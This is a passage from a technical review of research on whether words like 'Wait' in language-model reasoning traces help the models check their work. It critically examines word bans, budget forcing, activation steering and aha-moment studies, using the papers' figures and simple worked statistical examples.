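Banning a marker can leave longer remarks that serve the same purpose, and banning both can still leave the model checking its work silently. If accuracy holds because the model expresses doubt another way, the result shows only that no particular word is necessary, which is consistent with the instrumental view. To show that self-commentary doesn't help, an experiment would need a model that stops making such remarks in any form and still checks its work just as well.

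The judge's labels are a weak point. It was instructed to count unfinished responses as having no reflection, so the 4,096-token limit also affects these numbers on hard benchmarks, though less on GSM8K, where most traces finished. Language models can also label this kind of behavior very inaccurately. Kou and colleagues compared two of them with human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. The experts found that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences over reinforcement learning. One model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other's showed an increase, as the experts' did.

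A different problem with prompt suppression is that it often fails to remove the words. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction made some of the forbidden words, including "wait", more frequent. Listing a word in a prompt may make a model more likely to use it. The absence of the words therefore can't always explain the method's benefits.

Researchers can try to remove the checking itself. In Yan and colleagues' *ReflCtrl*, steering two R1-distilled models away from their reflection direction on GSM8K cut the tokens in reflective passages by 75% to 85%, but it also cut other tokens by 34% to 44%, so even this method doesn't isolate reflection. It also identifies reflective passages by keyword, so it would miss a check the model had rephrased.

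*First Try Matters* (2025) examines the same question in eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Most of their reflections confirmed an answer they already had, and a method for reducing reflection cut token use by 24.5% and accuracy by less than 2.9%. So a model can sometimes do without much of its checking, as well as the word "Wait", and stay almost as accurate. This is evidence against the idea that every "Wait" is useful, but a few may be, since a small number of corrections could account for the lost accuracy.

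### Training on traces without the words

Banning words that a model has learned to use may disrupt it, and any drop in performance could come from that disruption. Removing the words from the training examples avoids this problem. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model almost never wrote words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", so it could only pick up the habit from these traces.

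They made altered copies of the traces and trained a separate model on each. In some copies, they removed 20%, 50% or all of the keywords, using GPT-4o-mini to find the sentences that contained them. In others, they deleted, replaced or shuffled whole steps. The average below covers AIME 2024 and three other mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% | 16.7% |
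| Unaltered | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| 20% of keywords removed | 62.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% of keywords removed | 65.9% | 36.7% |
| All keywords removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the keywords have little effect. The loss of 3.3 points is small next to the total score but is a third of what the training had gained. But removing a fifth of the keywords lowered the score more than removing all of them, which makes no sense as a real effect. Differences of three or four points here are therefore probably noise, and the drop on AIME was two problems out of 30. The experiment is compatible with the words making no difference or adding a few points.

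The shuffled traces, which contained the same remarks and calculations in the wrong order, are more informative. The model trained on them did no better on average than the original model, yet it wrote about 210 keywords per AIME response, compared with 143 after training on unaltered traces. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

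This is strong evidence that the keywords alone are not enough. Training has to show the model how a doubt connects to the step before it and the correction after it. Removing the keywords left these connections in place, but deleting steps destroyed them. With two-thirds of the steps deleted, the average fell to 53.5%, even though the model used keywords 45 times as often as the original did.

*First Try Matters* offers a different reason why traces full of reflection make good training material. It found that they improve accuracy by making the model's first answer more likely to be right, not by teaching it to correct errors. If so, a model could benefit from training on other models' reflections even if its own reflections do little to improve its answers.

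### Text that only looks useless

People can be wrong about what a model needs. A person reading "Hmm, okay, so" in a trace will probably judge it dispensable. Some models trained by reinforcement learning produce text that looks much more wasteful than "Wait" does. It becomes impossible to follow, with stray names and fragments of other languages in the middle of a chemistry problem, before the model returns to plain English for the answer.

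A researcher tested whether QwQ used illegible passages in its reasoning on GPQA-Diamond. He cut each trace where it became illegible and made the model answer at once from only the readable part. Wrong answers rose by 36%. On the face of it, the illegible text helped QwQ more than words like "Wait" and "Hmm" helped the strongest models in the NoWait experiment.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The cut removed everything after the first illegible passage, including any later readable reasoning, and a readable trace cut at the same point might have lost as much. When the researcher drew 100 responses to each question, he found almost no correlation between how legible a response was and whether it was right (0.06 on average, where 1 would be perfect). QwQ also couldn't replace the removed text, whereas a model under a word ban can write "But", "There must be a mistake" or a word of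 Chinese instead and carry on.

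## What happens when the words are added

If "Wait" makes a model check its work, adding the word where the model wouldn't have written it should correct some wrong answers. It does, and the effect is large in models that seldom check their own text. The gains are smaller in reasoning models, and accuracy can fall when researchers keep adding the word. The cause of a gain is harder to establish, because an added "Wait" also makes the model write more and gives it another chance at the question.

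### Budget forcing

A reasoning model closes its trace with a special token and then writes its answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls when the trace ends. To shorten a trace, they insert the closing token early and make the model answer. To lengthen one, they replace the model's closing token with "Wait" and let the model continue. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to end its trace. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, spells the word out and counts three.

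Their model, s1-32B, is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini. When they added "Wait" four times, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. On AIME 2025 it rose from 8 problems to 11. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that scores can change significantly between runs with the same settings, because a tiny numerical difference can alter one token and then everything after it. A gain of two or three problems is therefore weak evidence.

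They also compared different words. In each row below except the first, they blocked the model's first two attempts to stop.

| Added at each attempt to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing (stop blocked) | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

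Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that "Wait" generally works best, but its lead over "Hmm" is one problem out of 728. Its lead over adding nothing is larger, at 14 MATH-500 problems and 9 science questions, so blocking the stop is evidently not enough. But a model that can't stop and gets no added word has to continue from a point where its training traces ended, so it may simply write worse text. A neutral word such as "Next" would have been a fairer comparison.

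A week later, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1, which they trained on R1's traces for the same questions. Adding "Wait" once or twice did not change its scores on either AIME test. It solved five more problems on MATH-500 and, with two additions, answered six more questions on GPQA-Diamond. Perhaps s1.1 already checks its work so often that one more prompt changes little, which would fit Hwang and colleagues' finding that it writes "wait" very often.

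### A better word, more text or another try

A gain from budget forcing has at least three possible explanations. The word "Wait" may itself matter, because objections tend to follow it in ordinary text. The extra tokens may matter whatever they contain, since each one gives the model more computation before it answers. Or the model may benefit from a second attempt, in which case "Let me solve this again" would work just as well.

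A second attempt can't raise accuracy by luck alone. Suppose each of two independent attempts is right with probability $p$, and when only one is right, the model settles on it with probability $q$. Its accuracy is then

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q$$

With $p = 0.5$ and a random choice between the two answers, accuracy stays at 50%. To reach the 56.7% that s1-32B scored, $q$ would have to be about 0.63. So another try helps only if the model can tell better than chance which answer to keep. Zhang and colleagues' probes suggest that reasoning models have this kind of information. Real second attempts aren't independent, because the model has just read the first one.

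### Adding "Wait" again and again

Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains for s1-32B levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and that blocking the model from stopping too often could send it into repetitive loops. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the method much further with three models distilled from R1. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as it approached 16,000. All their models and mathematics tests showed the same rise and decline.

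They argue that even the early gain is an illusion, and that each "Wait" mainly makes the model's answers more varied. In their simplified model, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve, centred on the best answer. If $d$ is the distance between the two centres and $s^2$ the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/2s^2}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

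Increasing the variance of the model's answers can raise the expected reward without making the model any better at finding the best answer. If $d = 3$ and the reward curve has a variance of 1, the expected reward is 0.030 when the answers also have a variance of 1. It rises to 0.081 at a variance of 8, because more answers land near the best one, and falls to 0.059 at 35, because most land too far away.

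Ghosal and colleagues support this with measurements of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose answers became more varied as they added "Wait", slowly at first and then steeply. This growing variety explains the decline in accuracy well but the early rise poorly. When a model is right 82% of the time, random changes should lower its score from the start, because far more of its answers are right than wrong. The gain of five points suggests that the first changes tended to be corrections. But some of the rise may have come from letting the model finish its work, since the same curves include traces that the researchers cut short.

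*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) raises the same problem about s1. Accuracy climbs steadily with trace length in the original plots, mostly because budget forcing lowers accuracy at the short end by stopping the model early. Results at the long end are inconsistent, since the fourth "Wait" raised the model's score and the fifth lowered it.

Muennighoff and colleagues hoped that budget forcing might go further in a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tried it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained this way with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers discarded the model's answer, reopened the trace with "Wait" and let the model continue. Before the training, the model's accuracy had risen with the length of its traces. The training removed that effect, and adding "Wait" made the model write more but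 did not bring the effect back.

### Errors the model takes for its own

The word has much larger effects in models that haven't learned to reason at length. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 of these models by placing the same error, for the same question, in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished response. When a user gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, a model explained that the answer is 2, but when its own response began with "The answer is 3", it ended its turn there without correcting the error.

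Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

The measure is 0% if the model corrects both equally often and 100% if it never corrects itself. The average was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" directly after the error cut the average by 89.3%, without any training. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer on trivial questions, on grade-school problems with an error inserted by GPT-4.1, and on harder problems with errors from real model solutions.

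| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's text | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

This is better evidence that the word itself has an effect than anything in *s1*. On the grade-school set, which has 1,313 problems, "Wait" scored more than 18 points higher than "But". The models could already correct the errors, since they did so for a user, and adding one word was enough to trigger the correction. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3's average across the three sets rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost level with the reasoning model R1-0528 at 90.8%.

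Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no correction words, while the typical example in two sets of reasoning traces contains 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 such traces, almost none of them mathematical, reduced its blind spot by 76%. These findings fit the incidental view of where the words come from and the instrumental view of what they do afterwards.

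The test can't show whether adding "Wait" helps in general, because every item contains an error. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and "Wait" repairs 61% of its wrong answers, as it did on the grade-school set. Accuracy would still fall if the word made more than 3.2% of the right answers wrong. Planted errors are also easier to repair than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. At a repair rate of 8%, accuracy would fall if "Wait" made more than about 0.4% of the right answers wrong.

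The design also doesn't rule out an effect of extra tokens. Tsui limited every response to 1,024 tokens to hold computation constant, but responses can still differ in length within that limit. A model that stops after "The answer is 3" uses almost none of the 1,024 tokens, and adding any word forces it to continue.

### Raising and lowering a direction

Activation steering can make a model reflect more without putting a word in its mouth. *From Emergence to Control* collects the activations at the last token before each "wait", which is often a full stop. For comparison, it takes the same kinds of token in places where no reflection follows within 100 tokens. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a self-reflection direction $v$. While the model runs, the researchers change the activation $h$ at one layer to

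$$\hat h = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v\rangle$$

The product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures the activation's component along $v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens this component and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. If the component is zero, the activation doesn't change.

The table compares this with forcing the model to continue by adding "wait". Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens. The first two rows are models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the other two never had that training.

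| Model and test | Unaltered | "Wait" added | Direction raised | Direction lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.1% (4,755) | 85.5% (10,122) | 87.4% (9,458) | 83.2% (3,716) |
| R1-distilled 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.8% (4,558) | 54.5% (9,629) | 58.2% (5,684) | 52.9% (3,319) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) | not given |

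Strengthening the direction made the traces longer and raised accuracy, but past a certain point the model reflected too much and did worse. Weakening it saved tokens with a small loss of accuracy. According to the paper's text, token use fell "often by more than 50%", but the largest reduction in its results is 32%.

Forced "wait" produced the longest traces in all four rows but much smaller gains, or losses. If extra tokens explained the gains, it should have done best. The result fits the indicator view, since the word was added without the internal state behind it. Forced "wait" lowered Llama's accuracy by four points on its own solutions, many of which were already right. When Tsui added "Wait" after planted errors in harder problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 19.4%.

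The steering result would be more convincing if compared with steering along a random direction of the same size, since any disturbance might, for example, make an untrained model finish its answers more often. Tsui ran that control for a different direction, which separates errors in the user's text from errors in the model's own. Steering Llama along this direction raised its correction rate for errors planted in grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while steering along a random direction left the rate at 1.9%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along Tsui's direction, so the word seems to prompt correction in some other way.

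### Features that follow the vocabulary

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, steered with much finer components. They trained a sparse autoencoder to break down one layer of an 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model into 65,536 features, then looked for those most active around ten words that are typical of R1's traces. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

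where $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is its average activity from two tokens before such a word to three tokens after, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ its average elsewhere. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and lower if it favours a few. Of the 200 highest-scoring features, they judged 46 to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. When they amplified these one at a time, 9 raised the MATH-500 score by at least half a point and 8 lowered it by up to four points.

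They tested seven features more fully, taking the majority answer from four attempts at each problem. These are three of them.

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | AIME tokens | MATH-500 | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 |

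Galichin and colleagues report in their abstract that amplifying such features improves performance by 2.2% and lengthens traces by 20.5%, but on MATH-500 those figures come from different features. Feature 4395 raised the score by 2.2 points and lengthened traces by only 5%. Feature 16778 lengthened them by 20.5% and raised the score by 0.8 points. The largest gain on AIME, four problems, came from a feature that made traces slightly shorter, so the gains don't depend on longer traces. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used MATH-500 both to choose promising features and to measure their effects.

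It is also unclear what these features represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features selected by comparing reasoning with other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the rest, they used a language model to find other non-reasoning texts that activated the features, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate them.

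A method that selects features by their activity around ten words is especially open to this objection. The gains are still real, since amplifying a feature can help whatever the feature represents. But if feature 61104 mostly tracks words like "perhaps", amplifying it may put the model in roughly the state it is in after writing such a word. The experiment would then be another way of adding the words, and poor evidence for a separate faculty of reasoning that the words express.

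### Which controls separate the explanations

Each of the three explanations needs its own control, and each study ran at most part of one.

| Explanation | Control needed | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | Neutral words at the same point, with traces of equal length | Muennighoff and colleagues and Tsui compared words, but no neutral ones and not at equal length |
| Extra tokens | Meaningless filler of the same length | *From Emergence to Control* compared forced "wait" with steering and reported both lengths |
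| A second attempt | A fresh attempt with the same number of tokens | Ghosal and colleagues compared repeated "Wait" with separate attempts |

Extra tokens are the least supported explanation for why added words help. Forcing a model to write "wait" used more tokens than steering and improved performance less, and s1-32B did worse when it had to continue without an added word. Gandhi and colleagues had already found that training on placeholder tokens did not help.

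Ghosal and colleagues divided a fixed token budget among several independent traces and took the most common answer, which gave up to 20% higher accuracy than extending one trace with "Wait". This shows that adding "Wait" repeatedly is a poor use of a large budget. It doesn't show what the first "Wait" does, because a single trace in a 16,000-token budget can be far past its best length, and because voting also selects among the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues reported the opposite result, that voting couldn't match s1-32B, but their votes came from the Qwen model before it was trained on the 1,000 traces.

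To isolate the effect of the word "wait", researchers could stop the same traces at the same points and continue them separately with "Wait", "Let me solve this again", a neutral sentence and a row of dots, keeping the final length equal. The traces would have to include both right and wrong answers. A second experiment could raise the self-reflection direction while banning "wait" and its substitutes. If accuracy still rose, the internal state would be improving it without the word.

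## Whether a stated change of mind is a real one

A model that writes "Wait, this isn't working" and switches to another method seems to have changed its mind. On the instrumental view, the reasoning should then take a different course, and the answer should depend on that change. Researchers who looked for such moments in small models found few, mostly in traces that ended with a wrong answer. Because a model usually changes course when it is already struggling, this is weaker evidence against the remarks than it seems. Experiments that restart a trace from a chosen sentence avoid this problem, and they suggest that some of these sentences do change the reasoning that follows.

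### Counting changes of course

The largest study is *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, which Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University published in January 2026. They trained small models with the kind of group-relative reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and saved a copy, or checkpoint, every 50 steps. At each checkpoint, the model attempted every test question eight times at each of four temperatures. The result was more than a million traces on three tasks:

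- 130 cryptic crossword clues
- the 500 problems of MATH-500
- 500 boards of Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player frees a car from a crowded grid

Qwen2.5-1.5B generated 723,200 of these traces. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B generated the rest, all of them on the mathematics problems.

A trace counted as containing a reasoning shift only if it included an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and the model revised its approach, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. A "wait" followed by the same calculation didn't count. A keyword search picked out possible cases, and GPT-4o then judged them, with instructions to be conservative.

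Six volunteers labelled 20 traces as a check, and GPT-4o's labels matched the majority's on 18. The volunteers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so the label is hard even for people to apply. They also followed a stricter rule than GPT-4o, which could count fixing a contradiction as a shift even if the method stayed the same.

GPT-4o found shifts in 6.31% of all the traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserve the term "aha moment" for something rarer. Let $P_i$ be a probability at checkpoint $i$. Question $q$ has an aha moment at checkpoint $k$ if

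$$P_i(\text{correct} \mid q) < \delta_1 \quad \text{for every } i<k$$

$$P_i(\text{shift} \mid q) < \delta_2 \quad \text{for every } i<k$$

$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta_3$$

The criteria are that the model has failed on the question at every earlier checkpoint, has rarely changed course on it before, and now does better when it changes course than it does on average. The usual threshold was one-eighth, so with eight attempts per question, no earlier attempt can be correct or include a change of course.

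Aha moments in this sense were very rare. On mathematics, the most favourable thresholds found in a search flagged between 8 and 92 of at least 10,000 pairs of question and checkpoint at each temperature. But the definition itself makes them rare, because a model that corrected itself often and well from the first checkpoint would never have one. The average gain among the flagged pairs ranged from −2.7 to 1.2 points, which is odd because the definition requires a gain.

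### How a helpful remark can look harmful

Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that changing course hurts accuracy, because a comparison like this can make a helpful remark look harmful, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model writes 100 traces on easy problems and 100 on hard ones. A certain remark makes a correct answer more likely on both kinds of problem, but it appears mostly on the hard ones.

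| Problems | Traces with the remark | Accuracy with it | Traces without the remark | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 95% | 90 | 90% |
| Hard | 90 | 30% | 10 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 36.5% | 100 | 83% |

The remark adds five points on easy problems and ten on hard ones. When all the problems are pooled, answers with the remark score more than 46 points lower than answers without it, because the comparison is then mostly between hard problems with the remark and easy problems without it.

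Something similar happened in the Princeton data, where the three tasks differed enormously in difficulty.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Traces with a shift had an accuracy of 2.57%, compared with 16.44% for the others, but the mix of tasks accounts for roughly four-fifths of that gap. About 83% of the shifts occurred on Rush Hour, where the model succeeded in only about 75 of 320,000 attempts. Even if shifts had made no difference within any task, traces with a shift would have had an accuracy of only about 5.2%. On crosswords, traces with a shift were twice as accurate as the others.

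### Comparing attempts at the same question

Mathematics is the one task on which shifts clearly went with lower accuracy. To find out whether difficulty explains this too, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same question, using a logistic regression of the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \alpha_q + \beta S + \gamma T$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the trace contains a shift and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the temperature, and $\alpha_q$ is each question's own baseline, which keeps shifts from looking harmful merely by being more common on hard questions. The last column of the table gives $\beta$ as the average change in the chance of a right answer.

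| Model | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without one | Raw gap | Gap within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

Comparing answers to the same question removes more than half of the gap in every model. (The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the average also covers questions that a model always or never solves, where a shift can hardly matter.) But the gap stays negative in all three models and is very unlikely to be due to chance, so question difficulty can't fully explain why shifts go with wrong answers in mathematics. On crosswords, the within-question estimate was 3.3 points in favour of shifts, which could easily be chance, and on Rush Hour it was practically zero.

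Pooling the two larger models in one regression widens the gap within questions to −14.6 points, wider than in either model alone. Llama is less accurate than Qwen2.5-7B and shifts more than three times as often, so the pooled estimate partly reflects differences between the models.

Like the earlier comparison of R1-Zero's responses to the same question, the regression doesn't adjust for how each attempt was going. Suppose a model tries one question 100 times and goes wrong in 50 of the attempts. It changes course in 10 of those 50, reaching the right answer in 3, and never changes course when its work is sound. Accuracy is then 30% in attempts with a shift and 56% in attempts without one. Yet the shifts only helped, raising the number of correct answers from 50 to 53.

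In one of the traces that the volunteers labelled, the problem asks how many values $a$ can take if $a$ and $b$ have a greatest common divisor of 210 and a least common multiple of $210^3$, with $a < b$. The model leaves out the prime factor 7, gets 210 for both $a$ and $b$, and writes that this contradicts $a < b$. It then changes course and concludes that there are infinitely many values, although the right answer is 8. GPT-4o labelled this change of course a shift, but the attempt had already failed before it.

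Such cases are typical, partly because a shift by definition requires the model to revise an earlier idea, and partly because of the prompts. The crossword prompt told the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever one of its checks failed. A shift that follows this instruction is designed to report a failure, and it isn't quite spontaneous.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a means of self-correction. Their own measurements fit the first half of this only in part. On crosswords and Rush Hour, shifts were more common in traces with high entropy. On mathematics they were less common there, with the odds falling by about 40% for each standard deviation of entropy. This is also awkward for the indicator view, although entropy in the choice of words is a different quantity from the confidence in an answer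 that *Reasoning Theater* measured with probes.

### Whether larger models do the same

Most of these results come from small models that gained little from their training. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 31% to 35% on MATH-500 and remained very poor at Rush Hour. Kou and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone hardly ever write "wait", so we would expect shifts to be rare here. The results are weak evidence about models that learned to reason from long traces in which "wait" is common.

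The paper's evidence on DeepSeek-R1 is less useful because its figures conflict. The main text reports that R1 shifted in 0.00% to 0.25% of its MATH-500 traces, depending on the temperature, but a table there gives 4.96%, and one in the appendix gives 4.70% to 5.17%. The higher figures are probably right, because the appendix lists the counts behind them (188 to 207 shifts in 4,000 traces). The appendix also describes R1's Rush Hour results as unavailable and then prints them, so its text seems to be older than its tables.

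Even the higher rate is surprisingly low for a model whose traces usually go through several rounds of reconsideration. One likely reason is that the mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens and GPT-4o received only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would have missed any later shift. R1 also got only about 53% of MATH-500 right, whereas a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces scored 89.5% in Kou and colleagues' tests, so R1 evidently wasn't working normally. Its accuracy was 20.4% with a shift and 54.3% without one, but these figures are weak evidence of how R1 behaves when it can write longer traces.

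### A second look on request

A model's spontaneous shifts in reasoning tend to come when things are going badly, but an experimenter can instead choose when to trigger one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let the model make a first attempt, then queried it again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Reconsidering after this cue raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.2% to 40.6%, but added less than half a percentage point on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

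The paper also counts how many answers changed in each direction on MATH-500, from which the last two columns below follow.

| Model | First attempt | After the cue | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose only because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. At the same rates, the cue would lower the accuracy of a model that started above about 51%. Qwen2.5-7B's result is more impressive because it corrected errors at twice the rate it introduced them. Llama's accuracy fell by more than four points, so the paper's general claim that triggered shifts "reliably improve performance" is too strong.

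The benefit was larger when the first attempt had high entropy. In a follow-up with three different cues, one standard deviation more entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by between 2.2 and 2.5, after adjusting for the question and the first result. The three cues worked about equally well, though all of them implied that something might be wrong. As with budget forcing, the model got another attempt as well as the cue, and a second query without the cue would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra attempt alone.

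### Changing a number and asking for the answer

Researchers can also alter a step the model has already written and see whether its answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with open models of 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, cut the trace off right after it, and made the model answer immediately.

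They altered each step in two settings. In one, the earlier steps were intact, which tests whether the model needs this step. In the other, the earlier steps also had altered numbers, which tests whether this step can lead the model to its answer without their support. Let $y^*$ be the model's original final answer, $s$ the step and $C$ the steps before it, with a prime for the altered versions. The True Thinking Score is

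$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big| + \big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

In an invented example, altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are altered. The score is the average of these two drops, 0.02 and 0.30, which is 0.16. The model hardly needs the step when the earlier ones are intact, but can use it when they are altered. Zhao and colleagues call a step with a score near zero "decorative", meaning that it looks like reasoning but has almost no effect on the answer.

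Few steps scored high. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, steps averaged about 0.03 on AIME problems, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. On the easier MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller model on pruned traces. By their own figures, its reasoning shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, although they report a 66% reduction.

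Most of the decorative steps are intermediate calculations, but Zhao and colleagues stress that self-verification steps, which they equate with aha moments, can be decorative too. In one example, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to $\cot x$ and then repeats the same algebra as a check. A check that confirms a finished answer should not change it, so a small effect on the answer when the earlier steps are intact is not evidence that the check was fake.

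Altering the earlier steps is a fairer test of self-verification. If the earlier working is wrong and the check is right, a model that used the check should follow it. In some cases the model still gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues took such cases and steered the model's activations along the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At the best layer, this corrected the answer in around 51% of them. They interpret the steering as making the model reason through checks it had ignored.

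Some of the 51% may come from disturbing a model that was wavering between two answers, so the figure needs a comparison with random steering. In a related test, where an altered step had misled the model, steering in a random direction corrected between 21% and 77% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset.

A trace can also matter as a whole when its individual steps score low. It often contains the same result several times, so changing one copy may have no effect because the others are still there. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, replaced whole traces in five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions. The models' own traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points over answering with no reasoning. Random tokens of the same length changed it by between −4 and 4 points, and a trace from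 another question by between −18 and 3. The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled raised it by at most 11 points. The content and order of a trace clearly matter, however many of its steps a model could do without.

### Restarting from one sentence

A more basic limitation of the True Thinking Score for studying self-commentary is that the model must answer immediately after the step, so it cannot follow a "Wait" with a check. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model continue instead. They had it write the rest of the trace 100 times starting just after a given sentence, and another 100 times starting just before it, so that the model had to write a new sentence in its place.

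Often the new sentence means much the same as the old one. If the model replaces "Wait, let me check" with "Hold on, is that right?", the comparison shows nothing about the effect of doubting. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning, as judged by a model that measures similarity between texts. If $p(a)$ is the share of those runs that end in answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share when the original sentence stays, the importance of the sentence is

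$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

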